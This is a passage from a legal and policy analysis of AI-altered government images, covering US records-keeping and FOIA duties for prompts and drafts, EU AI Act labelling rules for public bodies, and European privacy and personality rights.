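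After the first of the November hearings, Levy Armstrong called the charges "a clear targeted attack", MPR News reported. All the defendants have pleaded not guilty. On November 10 her side filed a supplement about a different alleged falsehood, arguing that the indictment misquoted her as saying "The time for judgment has come", Burris reports in *Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations*. The church's pastor had told the grand jury that she spoke of judgment beginning "in the House of God", which he recognised as scripture. No ruling on the main motions to dismiss has come to light, nor has any civil suit over the picture. The usual deadlines for defamation and Privacy Act claims would run until January 2028.

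If the case reaches a jury, the picture could matter more than Bondi's genuine photographs, because a weeping defendant looks remorseful and some viewers will read remorse as an admission. The nearest precedent is *Rideau v. Louisiana* (1963), in which a television station repeatedly broadcast the defendant's filmed confession to a sheriff. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction without examining what individual jurors thought. But a single picture is far less damaging than a confession, and the extensive reporting that the picture was false probably helps the defence. Jury selection would be the likely remedy, as in Doyle's case.

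### Personality rights and data protection in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information relating to an identifiable living person, even if it is false, so a deep fake of a real person counts. A ministry that publishes one needs a legal basis for using the person's data and must keep that data accurate. The person can demand erasure, complain to a regulator and claim compensation for financial loss and for distress, which the American Privacy Act does not cover. The EU's top court ruled in 2023 that the distress does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, though the claimant must prove it.

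A ministry that labels an image as AI-generated still needs a lawful reason to use the person's face. If a ministry posted a clearly labelled AI video of a named activist weeping in handcuffs, the label would weaken a claim that the video misinforms viewers, but the activist could still object to a public body using their likeness to humiliate them.

German courts also protect a general right of personality and have long treated hidden edits as a special problem. A business magazine once put the head of Ron Sommer, then chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, on another man's body and slightly stretched the face. In 2005 the Federal Constitutional Court held that even a satirical montage can violate personality rights if viewers cannot detect the manipulation, because they assume a photograph shows what a person really looks like. The magazine could invoke freedom of expression, but a ministry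 is bound by its duty of objectivity and would have a much weaker defence.

A 2016 EU directive also protects suspects by barring public authorities from describing them as guilty before a court has convicted them, or from using physical restraints to present them as guilty in public. Photographs like the one of Valentine in shackles might breach that rule. In *Allenet de Ribemont v. France* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights found that senior French police officers had violated the presumption of innocence by calling a man the instigator of a murder at a press conference.

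In Britain, government departments have no general immunity from libel claims. In 2023 the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, published a letter on X that wrongly suggested an academic, Kate Sang, supported Hamas. Donelan retracted the claim in 2024, and the department paid Sang £15,000.

Enforcement in Europe still has gaps. The GDPR lets each member state decide whether regulators may fine public bodies, and Germany largely exempts them. These rights would also not help much against another country's government. If a Russian embassy in an EU capital posted an AI video of a local politician in handcuffs, Russia would probably claim state immunity in any lawsuit.

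## Records of AI-made official content

The public does not know how the White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong came to show tears. The answer is probably in a file, such as a prompt given to an AI tool or a message approving the result. Two statutes determine whether officials must keep such files. The Federal Records Act covers departments and agencies, including Homeland Security, which posted the genuine photograph. The Presidential Records Act, whose controls are much weaker, covers the White House, which posted the false one. Both laws require officials to keep evidence of what they did, but neither requires a picture to be accurate.

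### What counts as a record

Under the Federal Records Act, recorded information in any format is a record if it meets two conditions. An agency must have made or received it under federal law or in the course of public business. The agency must also have preserved it, or have reason to, as evidence of the government's activities or for the information it contains. An employee's holiday photograph fails the first condition, and a rough note that nobody else sees usually fails the second.

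Agencies must also create records that provide "adequate and proper documentation" of their decisions and essential transactions. They may destroy a record only under a schedule of retention periods approved by the National Archives and Records Administration, which oversees federal recordkeeping.

The newest guidance on AI is the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, sent to agencies on August 21, 2026. It states that using an AI tool does not by itself create a federal record. The status of a prompt or an output depends on whether the agency relies on it in a decision, uses it for official business, circulates it or stores it in an agency system. Each agency makes that judgment for itself. The five common uses of AI listed in the guidance all involve text, such as summarising documents or drafting a report. The guidance doesn't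 discuss images or social media posts, so applying it to an altered photograph takes some inference.

### One post, item by item

Suppose a press officer at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) asks an AI tool to darken the sky and remove a parked car in a staff photographer's picture of a flooded street. The tool returns eight versions. The officer sends three to a supervisor, who picks one by email. FEMA posts it on X with the caption "Main Street this morning". Two days later a resident points out that the water in the picture is a metre too deep, and FEMA replaces the picture with the original.

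The source photograph is a record because a government employee took it on duty to document a disaster. FEMA's records schedule sets how long to keep it, and agencies often keep pictures of major events permanently. The main danger is that an editor will save the altered version over the original, which would destroy a record without authority.

The published picture is a record too. The National Archives' 2014 guidance on social media lists several questions for agencies to ask about a post, including whether it is evidence of the agency's work, whether the information exists only on the platform, and whether the agency uses the platform to convey official information. If the answer to any of them is yes, the post is likely to be a record. FEMA must keep the caption with the picture, because the caption presented a darkened image as a particular street on a particular morning. The government-wide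 schedules don't set a retention period for finished posts of this kind, so the agency needs its own schedule and must treat the posts as permanent until it has one.

The supervisor's emailed approval is a record because it documents a decision. Most agencies keep senior officials' email permanently and other employees' email for about seven years. If the supervisor had approved the picture orally, there might be no record. Agencies must document substantive oral decisions, but few press offices would think choosing a picture counts as one.

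The five versions that only the press officer saw are probably not records, because the National Archives treats AI results that an agency never acts on as non-records. Under federal regulations, a draft is a record if someone circulated it for approval and it contains unique information that helps explain what the agency did. If one of the two versions that the supervisor rejected showed the true water level, it meets that test, because it proves that the supervisor had an accurate picture and chose another. Even so, the agency might not keep it long, since the schedule for public affairs work lets agencies destroy drafts and preliminary artwork for social media posts once they no longer need them.

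The prompt is the hardest item to classify. The National Archives treats a prompt as a likely record if the agency has saved it in its own system and someone has circulated it or used it for more than personal convenience. FEMA's officer typed the prompt into a tool and showed it to nobody. If the tool was a commercial service such as ChatGPT, the agency has not necessarily "received" the copy on the provider's servers. On this reading, the prompt isn't a record, but pasting it into the email to the supervisor would have made it one.

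That line is arbitrary, and there is a good argument for keeping the prompt anyway. Agencies must keep records that protect the rights of people affected by government actions. The prompt may be the only evidence of whether the officer asked for deeper water in the picture or the tool added it unasked. That difference would matter a great deal if a shopkeeper abandoned a business because of the picture.

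An agency might not have to keep a prompt even if it is classified as a record. Agencies may destroy "transitory" records, which they need for less than 180 days, as soon as they are finished with them. They may destroy "intermediary" records, which they use to create a later record, once the later record exists. An agency could call a prompt intermediary and delete it as soon as the resulting post is published. But the schedule for intermediary records excludes material needed as evidence of decision-making, and a prompt used to change what a photograph shows fits that exclusion fairly well.

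The last item is the name and version of the tool. Off-the-shelf software is not a record, so this information survives only if someone writes it down or the image file contains it. The National Archives' 2015 guidance on metadata (data that describe a file) requires basic details for permanent electronic records, such as a title, description, creator and date. It has no field for an AI tool because it predates the popular image generators, so the description would be the natural place to name the tool. The Pentagon has its own metadata rules. Data embedded in the image can also identify the tool, as they did for the White House's golden eagle picture, and content credentials can store the tool's name automatically.

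### Stricter and more flexible rules

The U.S. Army (2025) set a much stricter rule a year before the National Archives' memo. It requires those who run its AI systems to capture all user interactions, including prompts and generated content, and keep them as official records. The Army said it was concerned that tools that speed up work could also help people evade records and freedom-of-information rules "on a large scale". Under its rule, FEMA's prompt and all eight versions would be records. This removes doubt about what to keep, but storing every misspelt query and abandoned idea makes the important prompts harder to find.

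Australia leaves more to agencies' judgment. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* recommends that agencies decide, based on risk, which AI outputs and associated prompts, inputs and sources to keep. This approach suits altered photographs better than the American memo's, because the agency has to consider the source and the prompt together with the result. A health department could discard the prompt for a cartoon water bottle, but it would have strong reasons to keep everything used to make an altered picture of a named person.

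The American approach is reasonable for text. If an official asks a chatbot for a first draft and then rewrites it, readers can judge the final version without seeing the prompt. They can't judge an altered photograph this way, because they can't tell from the picture which parts the camera recorded.

### Why a screenshot is not enough

A case about White House email suggests that a screenshot of each post is not an adequate record. In January 1989, the journalist Scott Armstrong and others sued to stop officials from erasing computer tapes of White House messages. The government argued that paper printouts were enough. In *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1993), the D.C. Circuit disagreed, because the printouts could leave out who had received a message and when. It held that a printout can replace an electronic record only if it contains all the significant information in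 the original.

A screenshot of FEMA's post shows the picture, the caption and perhaps the time, but not the full-resolution file, the embedded metadata or any text description written for blind readers. This may matter little for a genuine photograph, but if the picture was altered, the missing data may be the best evidence of the alteration.

The ruling does not require agencies to keep every original file for ever. In *Public Citizen v. Carlin* (1999), the same court let the National Archives authorise agencies to delete electronic originals after copying them into a proper recordkeeping system. A press office can therefore delete its working files if it has saved a complete copy of each post in such a system.

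### When an agency withdraws a picture

An agency may take a false picture off its account, and usually should. The Federal Records Act limits when the agency can destroy its own copy, so FEMA would have to keep both the altered picture and its replacement for as long as its records schedule requires. It should also record who withdrew the picture and why. The same applies to the weather service's Whata Bod map.

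Copies made by the public can prove what an account posted, but not who altered the picture, what that person asked the AI tool to do or whether a superior knew. Those facts can decide a defamation or Privacy Act lawsuit, where much depends on what the publisher knew or intended. Victims usually have about two years to sue, and an agency could lawfully delete many of its working files in that time. However, anyone who reasonably expects a lawsuit has a general legal duty to stop routine deletion of relevant material, and an agency that has just withdrawn a false picture of a real person ought to expect to be sued.

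### Who can enforce preservation

Members of the public have little power to enforce these record-keeping rules. Henry Kissinger, as secretary of state, had staff transcribe his telephone calls, and he later gave the transcripts to the Library of Congress on terms that restricted access. Journalists and others sued for them. In *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980), the Supreme Court held that private people cannot sue under the Federal Records Act to recover documents, even wrongly removed ones. It also held that, under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), an agency does not "withhold" a document it no longer has.

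The Act instead relies on officials to enforce it. An agency head who learns that records were unlawfully altered or destroyed must notify the Archivist, who heads the National Archives, and must ask the Attorney General to sue if there is reason to think the records can be recovered. If the agency head does nothing, the Archivist must make the request and tell Congress. All three officials work for the President, which weakens the system when the White House is willing to let the records disappear.

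Later decisions gave private plaintiffs a limited role. In *Armstrong v. Bush* (1991), the D.C. Circuit allowed them to challenge an agency's recordkeeping guidelines as inadequate and to sue when an agency head or the Archivist fails to ask the Attorney General to act. They still cannot directly sue an employee who breaks the rules by deleting a file. So a journalist couldn't sue the FEMA press officer for deleting the prompt, but might challenge a FEMA policy requiring every press officer to delete prompts.

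A 2025 dispute shows the limits of suing over deleted records. Senior officials had discussed strikes in Yemen on the messaging app Signal, with some messages set to delete automatically. Judge James Boasberg ordered them to alert the acting Archivist to messages at risk of deletion, so that the Attorney General could be asked to act. The order did not recover messages that had already been deleted. Synthetic images pose the same problem because a lawsuit usually starts after someone notices the fake, and by then the AI tool's history may be empty.

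### The President's records

The Presidential Records Act of 1978 made the records of future presidents public property. Before that, presidents had treated their papers as their own. The Act covers material that the President, the Vice President and their staffs create or receive in carrying out official duties, including electronic files, and excludes purely private material. A picture posted on the White House account should qualify, as should staff messages about it.

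The President controls presidential records while in office. To destroy any, the President must judge that they no longer have administrative, historical, informational or evidentiary value, and must first ask for the Archivist's views in writing. If the Archivist thinks Congress may be interested, the President must wait 60 days and may then go ahead unless Congress has passed a law to stop it. Courts will not review how a president manages records that everyone agrees are presidential. They can review the guidelines that separate presidential records from other kinds, although a federal judge in 2012 refused to make the National Archives retrieve taped interviews that Bill Clinton had kept as personal. If President Trump treated his Truth Social pictures as personal, outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

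Deleting a post does not change its status as a record. In 2017 the Archivist told senators that the White House had a duty to preserve the President's official tweets, including deleted ones, and that White House officials said they were doing so.

On April 1, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the whole Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional and that the President "need not further comply with its dictates", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*. The office argued that Congress has no power to regulate a president's papers and that doing so intrudes on the presidency. It said the 1977 decision upholding the seizure of Nixon's papers concerned a narrower law that responded to the emergency of Watergate, and that the decision was wrong in any case. Just Security's *The Presidential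 Records Act is Constitutional* notes that earlier presidents had complied without serious objection and that almost no scholar had questioned the Act.

The next day the White House counsel, David Warrington, told staff to keep preserving work material, but under looser rules. They had to keep text messages only if the texts were the sole record of a decision or action, or held information not available elsewhere. Historians, press-freedom advocates and watchdog groups sued. On May 20, in *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered White House staff to comply with the Act. He found that the Act is probably constitutional, since Congress may regulate federal property and organise the work of the executive branch. On the claimed burden, he noted that the government had offered no evidence of what compliance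 cost, and that the new White House policy voluntarily imposed similar duties.

In the ruling, Bates found a substantial risk that the White House would lose messages on personal devices and records that the President or Vice President created themselves. Government lawyers conceded that what the President creates on a personal device would typically have historical value, yet the new policy did not cover it. If the President or an aide used a chatbot on a personal phone to improve a photograph and then posted the result, the prompt and the original could easily be lost. The Act, by contrast, requires staff who use a non-official messaging account for presidential business to copy the message to an official account within 20 days.

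The order does not bind Trump or Vice President JD Vance, because courts are generally unwilling to command a president in performing official duties. It does bind staff who receive records from them, including chief of staff Susie Wiles and deputy chief of staff Stephen Miller, as CBS News reported. By the end of May the administration had told Bates that it was complying (Foretek, 2026, *White House Says It's Following Presidential Records Law*).

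The government appealed in June. Bates paused the rest of the case but left the order in force, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Historical Association v. Trump*. In the *Brief of Amici Curiae by Former National Archives and Records Administration Officials* (2026), former leaders of the National Archives told the appeals court that the Act places a minimal burden on the executive branch. At the October 16 hearing, judges pressed the government's lawyer to name a limit on the President's authority over work documents, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. The court had not ruled by mid-November. Johnson (2026) noted in *Do Americans own the president's papers?* that the case could reach the Supreme Court.

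If the administration wins, the Act would not require the White House to keep any file behind a synthetic picture, though other duties, such as preserving evidence for a lawsuit, would remain. The Levy Armstrong picture dates from January 2026, when the White House still accepted the Act, so its files should exist unless somebody has broken the law.

### Asking for prompts and drafts

FOIA gives anyone the right to request agency records, but it does not cover the White House Office. Presidential records generally become open to requests five years after a president leaves office, and a president can restrict some categories of records for up to twelve years. The files behind the White House's picture of Levy Armstrong will therefore stay closed until about January 2034.

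Anyone could file a FOIA request with Homeland Security now. The department should have the original photograph, an agent's footage of the arrest, and its side of any correspondence with the White House about the picture. It could withhold some of this while the prosecution continues, because FOIA protects law enforcement records whose release would interfere with proceedings. It would also probably claim that exchanges with the President's advisers are privileged.

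If a reporter asks FEMA for every prompt and draft behind the flood picture, FEMA must first decide whether it has any agency records. Under FOIA, these are documents that an agency created or obtained and that it controls when the request arrives. The Federal Records Act uses a different test, so a prompt that FEMA never had to keep may still be open to a request if it is on an agency system. A work-related prompt in an employee's personal account may also count, since the D.C. Circuit held in 2016 that FOIA still applies to agency records that the agency's head keeps in a private email account.

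FEMA could then rely on the exemption for internal deliberations, which protects drafts and advice that precede a decision. The exemption fits the rejected versions well. It fits the prompt for the published picture less well, because that prompt reads more like an instruction than advice and the public has already seen the result. Since 2016, agencies have also had to show that they reasonably foresee harm from releasing such material. Disclosing the words "darken the sky and remove the car" seems unlikely to cause any. No court appears to have ruled on a prompt of this kind.

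A FOIA request for a prompt fails if the prompt is gone, because FOIA doesn't oblige agencies to create records. FEMA would not have to run the tool again, and a second run would probably produce a different picture anyway. The National Archives notes that some AI products let employees turn the log of their prompts on or off, so the person who altered a picture may also decide whether anyone can find out how. Agencies could prevent this by keeping the log on for staff who publish images. Congress has given the Archivist power to decide for every agency whether a type of information is a record, but the August 2026 memo leaves that decision mainly to the agencies.

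## EU labelling law applied to public bodies

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has required public bodies to label some of the AI-made content they publish. Labelling is meant to inform people when they see the content, whereas American records law gives the public little chance of finding out how officials made a picture.

Article 50 contains four duties. Companies that make chatbots must ensure that people know they are talking to a machine, and companies that make generative tools must put machine-readable signals in the output. Organisations that use AI to read emotions or sort people by biometric data must inform those people. Organisations that publish deep fakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, must label them. This last duty matters most for official communications.

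The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026) contains guidelines with dozens of examples. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved the text on July 20, 2026, but the guidelines applied only once formally adopted in all languages, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). By early November, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) offered them in 23 languages. They reportedly appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, on November 12 as C/2026/6005. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) had described the July text as final, so large changes are unlikely, but anyone relying on exact wording should use the November version.

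### Public authorities as deployers

The labelling duty falls on "deployers", which the AI Act defines as people or bodies that use an AI system under their own authority, expressly including public authorities and agencies. A ministry has that authority if it decides what a tool is for and how staff use it, even if the software runs on a company's servers. The deployer is the ministry rather than the press officer who types the prompt, and this remains true when a freelancer does the work under the ministry's control.

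The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A minister who posts a deep fake of the family dog on a private account does not have to label it. A realistic AI-generated picture of a government project on the same account probably does need a label, because governing is the minister's occupation. This test is broader than the American one for social media accounts because it does not depend on whether the minister purported to speak for the government.

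The definition of a deployer leaves two gaps for public bodies. A ministry that reposts a deep fake made by a supporter is not a deployer, because it had no authority over the supporter's use of AI. The Commission only encourages it to keep existing labels and help viewers recognise the content. The second gap concerns hired agencies. In the Commission's example, a company orders an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI, which makes the agency the deployer. A ministry in the same position would have no duty to label a poster bearing its name, so it should write a labelling duty into the contract.

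Article 50 also applies to deployers outside the EU who foresee people using their content there, and the Commission says this includes deployers who post deep fakes on the open internet. Read literally, the rule covers the X accounts of the White House and of Russian embassies anywhere in the world. The White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong needs no label because it dates from before August 2. If a regulator tried to fine a foreign government over a later picture, that government would probably claim state immunity.

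### Marking and labelling

The company that makes an AI tool, which the Act calls the provider, must mark the tool's output so that software can recognise it as AI-made, and must make a means of detection available. The deployer, such as a ministry using the tool, is responsible for the label. It can't rely on the provider's invisible watermark, because the public would need a special tool to find it. If a city posts an AI-generated video of its mayor without telling viewers on screen that it is AI-generated, the city has not complied, even if the provider has met its own duty with a perfect watermark.

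A public body can also be a provider. A tax office that builds its own chatbot must design it to tell people that it is AI. The Act exempts providers when this is obvious, but the Commission accepts this exemption only when almost no doubt remains, and a service open to children and elderly people will rarely qualify. A city that builds its own image generator must mark the images and label any deep fakes it publishes.

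Providers do not have to mark standard editing. The Commission's examples include red-eye removal, minor cropping, brightening and spell-checking. They must mark a replaced face, a realistic copy of someone's voice, or the removal of an object where that changes what the picture means. Tools on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to comply, so for most popular image generators the marking duty took effect only days ago.

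The label must reach each viewer by the time they first see or hear the content, so a notice in a website's terms of use is not enough. A label at the start of a video is normally sufficient, but it should reappear if the video plays on a loop where people arrive partway through, such as in a hospital waiting room. Labels must also meet existing accessibility rules, including the EU's 2016 directive on public sector websites. Public bodies can use a platform's own labelling button if the resulting label makes clear that the content is AI-made.

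### What makes something a deep fake

The Act defines a deep fake as an image, video or sound recording that AI has made or manipulated, that resembles an existing person, object, place, entity or event, and that would falsely appear to a person to be "authentic or truthful".

The image of Levy Armstrong fits the definition if an AI tool added the tears to her face, but Article 50 does not apply at all if someone painted them by hand. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, covers manipulated images made with any tool, but it places duties on the largest platforms and not on the ministry that posts the image.

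Resemblance requires a high level of similarity but not an exact copy. The deployer should judge it objectively by comparing distinctive features with those of the real subject. A video of an unnamed speaker with a well-known politician's face and manner would qualify.

The Commission reads "existing" very broadly, to include anything that could plausibly exist or could have existed. It excludes only the plainly unreal, such as a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower or elephants driving cars. It reasons that a plausible invention can deceive people as well as a copy can. That is true, but this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the word, and the Court of Justice might prefer a narrower one.

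The broad reading has large effects on public bodies. The AI-generated family on a flu poster does not count as misinformation under the American accuracy rules. In the EU, the health ministry may well have to label it, because the family resembles people who could exist and viewers may assume that real people posed for the picture. AI-generated clips of pensioners getting vaccinated would almost certainly need a label in the EU, though the American ban on covert propaganda seems to allow them.

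The last element of the definition is that the content falsely appears to be authentic or truthful. Authenticity concerns where content came from and how it was made, while truthfulness concerns whether its facts are right. Falsely appearing to be either is enough to meet this element. The test is objective, so a press office must label a picture that would mislead people even if it only wanted an attractive illustration. People are not deceived if the context means they don't expect authenticity. A photorealistic picture is more likely to be a deep fake, but it isn't always one.

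The Commission judges chatbots by what an average member of the likely audience would understand, but it rejects that standard for deep fakes. A deep fake may need a label if it would mislead children, elderly people or others who know little about AI, provided they are foreseeably part of the audience. A White House meme could therefore need a label because some grandparents may not recognise it as a meme. Deployers need not plan for everyone whom a stranger's repost might reach, so a public body can treat staff as the audience for a staff newsletter. It can assume much less about who will see posts from an official account open to the whole country.

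Trivial edits do not create a deep fake. The Commission's examples include correcting colour and removing a passer-by from the background, but it is stricter about journalistic photographs, where heavy editing of the background can change what people believe. An official photograph of a disaster is much closer to journalism than to advertising. Erasing a parked car from a picture of a flooded street might count as trivial, but making the water look deeper would not.

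### Satire and mixed content

A lighter rule applies to deep fakes in works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. The deployer must still disclose the use of AI, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The Commission's example of satire is an image that places a real politician in a scene clearly meant to mock policies the politician supported.

The satire must be evident to the people who see it. If the style, the place of publication and the audience's expectations leave this unclear, the ordinary labelling rule applies. A satirical magazine meets this condition easily, but a ministry's account is a poor setting for satire because people go there for information.

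The Commission's view is that when a deep fake mixes information with entertainment, the informative character always prevails and the deployer must use the standard label. If a transport ministry posts an AI video in which a realistic copy of the minister raps the new rail timetable, the video needs that label because the ministry wants passengers to believe the departure times, even though the performance is a joke. The rule is sensible because viewers who are meant to believe one part can't be sure which other parts are invented. Under the same rule, calling the arrest picture a meme would not exempt the White House from the standard label, because the post announced a real arrest.

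Another argument for applying the lighter rule sparingly to governments is that it exists to protect freedom of expression and the arts. These are mainly rights that people hold against the state, so a ministry has a weak claim to the rule.

### Text and human review

Deployers must also label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission's list of these matters includes politics, public services, law enforcement, public health, security and environmental protection, so it covers almost everything a public body writes for the public. Letters to individuals, internal memos and chatbot answers that only the person who asked can see do not count as "published".

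Most official text could qualify for an exception in the Act. The deployer does not have to label text if a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised real control over it, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A reviewer must know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. The Commission does not count spelling checks, checks by another AI system or cursory approval as review. It adds that the public should easily be able to find out who is responsible and how to contact them.

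Two of the Commission's examples come from the public sector. A weather institute that posts an AI-generated storm warning on social media, with advice on precautions, must label it unless a person has reviewed it. An AI-generated public safety warning needs no label if an official approves it before publication and the civil protection agency takes responsibility for it, even if it contains as much AI writing and the danger to the public is as great.

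An AI-generated storm warning that nobody has checked can comply with Article 50 if it is labelled, even if it names the wrong valley. Issuing it unchecked may be reasonable at night with one forecaster on duty, since a late warning can be worse than a slightly wrong one. On an ordinary working day, the exception gives agencies a good reason to check their text, because they then don't have to label it. A signature without a real check does not qualify. If AI wrote the references in a document like the "Make America Healthy Again" report, a signed clearance form would not have met the exception, because anyone who checked the facts would have found that some of the cited papers did not exist.

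The exception from labelling no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes to a text after sign-off. Suppose a city health office approves an AI-drafted notice telling residents to boil tap water for three minutes. An editor then asks a chatbot to shorten it for X, and the short version omits the boiling time. The city must label that version or have someone competent check it again. An automatic spelling correction should not end the exception.

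The rules on translation are less clear. The Commission treats AI translation as standard editing, which providers need not mark. But its example of a translation that needs no label is one that a person has reviewed, which suggests that an unreviewed one might need a label. A city that uses AI to translate an approved notice into Vietnamese should probably have a Vietnamese speaker review it. The reviewer would also catch mistakes, such as a wrong number, that would remain if the city only added a label.

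Human review removes the need for a label only for text. An agency must label an AI-generated deep fake video even if an official has inspected it frame by frame.

### Three hard cases

If a Belgian minister records a health message in Dutch and the ministry uses AI to produce an Arabic version in the minister's own voice, the ministry should label the recording. One spoken sentence at the start would be enough. Listeners would otherwise believe that the minister had spoken Arabic, and authenticity also covers how a recording was made. This applies even if the minister has agreed and the translation is accurate, though there is a fair argument that nobody is then deceived about anything important. The Commission treats cloned voices of a podcast's regular presenters discussing the news as a deep fake, and its test does not consider consent. The closest thing to an exemption is for synthetic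 voices that let people with disabilities communicate. It covers the provider's duty to mark output, so it would not clearly excuse the ministry from labelling even if the minister had lost the ability to speak.

A city might publish a photorealistic AI image of a library it plans to open in 2029. On the Commission's reading, an image can be a deep fake if what it shows could plausibly exist, as this library could, so the question is whether the image falsely appears authentic or truthful. On a sign at the building site, it is probably not a deep fake, because most people would see that it shows a plan. On social media without a caption, some residents would think the library was finished. Even with a caption, the image may mislead residents if it flatters the plan. The Commission counts an AI advertisement as a deep fake if it misleads buyers by making a product look better than it is, and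 an image showing mature trees that are not in the approved design is similar. The caption "AI-generated image of the planned library" would satisfy Article 50, but residents would still expect the trees. An equally flattering picture made with ordinary architectural software needs no label, because AI didn't make it.

A cartoon of a real event is usually the easiest of these cases. The Commission lists an AI-generated cartoon of an existing image of a historical event as something that is not a deep fake, so a museum could publish a cartoon version of a photograph of the fall of the Berlin Wall without a label. A harder case is a police force publishing a cartoon of last night's protest that shows demonstrators throwing stones when nobody did. No viewer would mistake the drawing for a photograph, but many might believe that demonstrators threw stones. The definition of a deep fake covers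 content that falsely appears truthful, so a lawyer could argue that the cartoon needs a label. That argument would probably fail, given the Commission's example, and a label saying that AI drew the picture would not correct the false claim about the stones. Germany's duty of objectivity deals with this kind of falsehood much better.

### Law enforcement

Deployers do not have to label deep fakes or AI-generated text if the law authorises the use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The law must set out the purposes and circumstances of permitted use and contain safeguards for other people's rights, but it does not have to name a particular AI system. Public authorities outside law enforcement can also use the exception if a law gives them such a task. The Commission's examples are an AI-generated video of events that never happened and an AI-generated police warning about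 a terrorist threat, posted on social media without human review.

Leaving the video unlabelled makes sense in an undercover investigation, since a label would defeat its purpose. The terrorist warning is a strange example because it is addressed to the public, errors in it could cause panic, and a label takes almost no time to add. Police may omit the label under the exception but don't have to, and a careful force would have an officer read the warning before issuing it.

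Whether the exception applies depends on the purpose of each use. A police force that makes a recruitment video with the same tool must follow the normal rules. A force might claim that a degrading altered picture of an arrested person helps prevent crime by deterring it, but it would need a law authorising such pictures and would find the safeguards hard to meet. A police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must always identify itself as AI.

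### The code, the regulators and the fines

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on June 10, 2026. According to Faegre Drinker, it generally asks providers for several layers of machine-readable marking and asks deployers to label deep fakes and certain AI text. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate. If a public body signs the code, regulators will mainly check whether the body follows it, and may reduce a fine in light of its efforts. A body that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies. The Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their measures with the code's, so the code is likely to become the practical standard for them too.

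National regulators do most of the enforcement. The EU's AI Office has a limited role, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU institutions, which also have stricter internal rules on AI images. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to the regulator, even if they are not shown in the picture. This is an advantage over American law, under which nobody can sue over a picture that injures no one in particular.

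Finding the right regulator may take some work. Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) found in April that most of the countries surveyed would divide enforcement among several authorities, and that nine, including the Netherlands, had given powers to their telecoms regulators. ADAPT Centre's *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* instead lists the Dutch data protection authority as the main body there. By June, only four of 21 states (Denmark, Finland, Italy and Slovenia) had a national AI law in force, according to Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026). Germany's parliament completed its law in July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law*.

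The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For EU institutions the maximum is €750,000. National public bodies have no common rule, because Article 99(8), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, leaves each member state to decide how far its regulators may fine public authorities, as the EU's data protection law does. A city in one country could therefore face a large fine for a post that would bring no fine in another. No comparison of the member states' rules seems to exist.

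There is a case for exempting public bodies from fines, since fining a ministry mostly moves public money from one budget to another. Regulators that cannot fine public bodies should still be able to investigate and demand a correction. But a ministry may control its regulator's budget, and a minister who wants to keep an unlabelled picture online would have little to lose by contesting the demand. No fine on a public body under Article 50 is known so far.

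### China, India and South Korea

Labelling laws in Asia mostly regulate AI companies and platforms, and reach government press offices only indirectly. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, mainly bind online services, but they also require users who post AI-generated content to declare it. They make no exception for state bodies, so a ministry posting on Weibo appears to be covered, although the regulator would be enforcing the rules against its own government. India's 2026 amendments to its rules for online intermediaries put the duty on platforms, and the largest must ask users whether their content is synthetic. An Indian ministry posting on one of these would be asked the same question. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires "AI business operators" to label generated content. State agencies can be operators if they develop AI or offer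 services that use it, but an agency that makes a poster with a commercial image generator is probably only a user, with no duty to label.

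## How agencies regulate their own use

Outside the EU, few laws specify when a press office must label an AI-made picture, so staff mostly work under policies that their own agencies wrote. An agency can tailor such a policy to its work and update it in weeks, but it can also drop the policy just as quickly, and outsiders can seldom enforce it.

The most detailed published example is the US Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Instruction 5400.19), which took effect on July 28, 2025. Government Communications, which sets standards for press and campaign staff across the British government, has a shorter and more permissive policy. Politico reported on March 31, 2026, that the European Commission, Parliament and Council had banned fully AI-generated images and video from their press work.

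| | US Defense Department | EU Commission, Parliament and Council | UK Government Communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may staff make? | Any format, if AI informs the public better than other means | No fully AI-generated images or video; AI may improve image quality | Any format, if it does not mislead |
| What must they label? | Content in which AI made a central part, and all AI-made or AI-edited visuals | Internal guidelines, not public | Copies of real people and AI services such as chatbots; other uses if a label supports the campaign's message |
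| Who reviews it? | Staff named in an oversight plan | Internal guidelines, not public | The communicator who made it and the person leading the activity |
| What must they document? | AI use and review, in each product's metadata; wider use in reports up the chain of command | Internal guidelines, not public | Consent to copy a person's likeness; changes to the policy |

### When the Pentagon requires a notice

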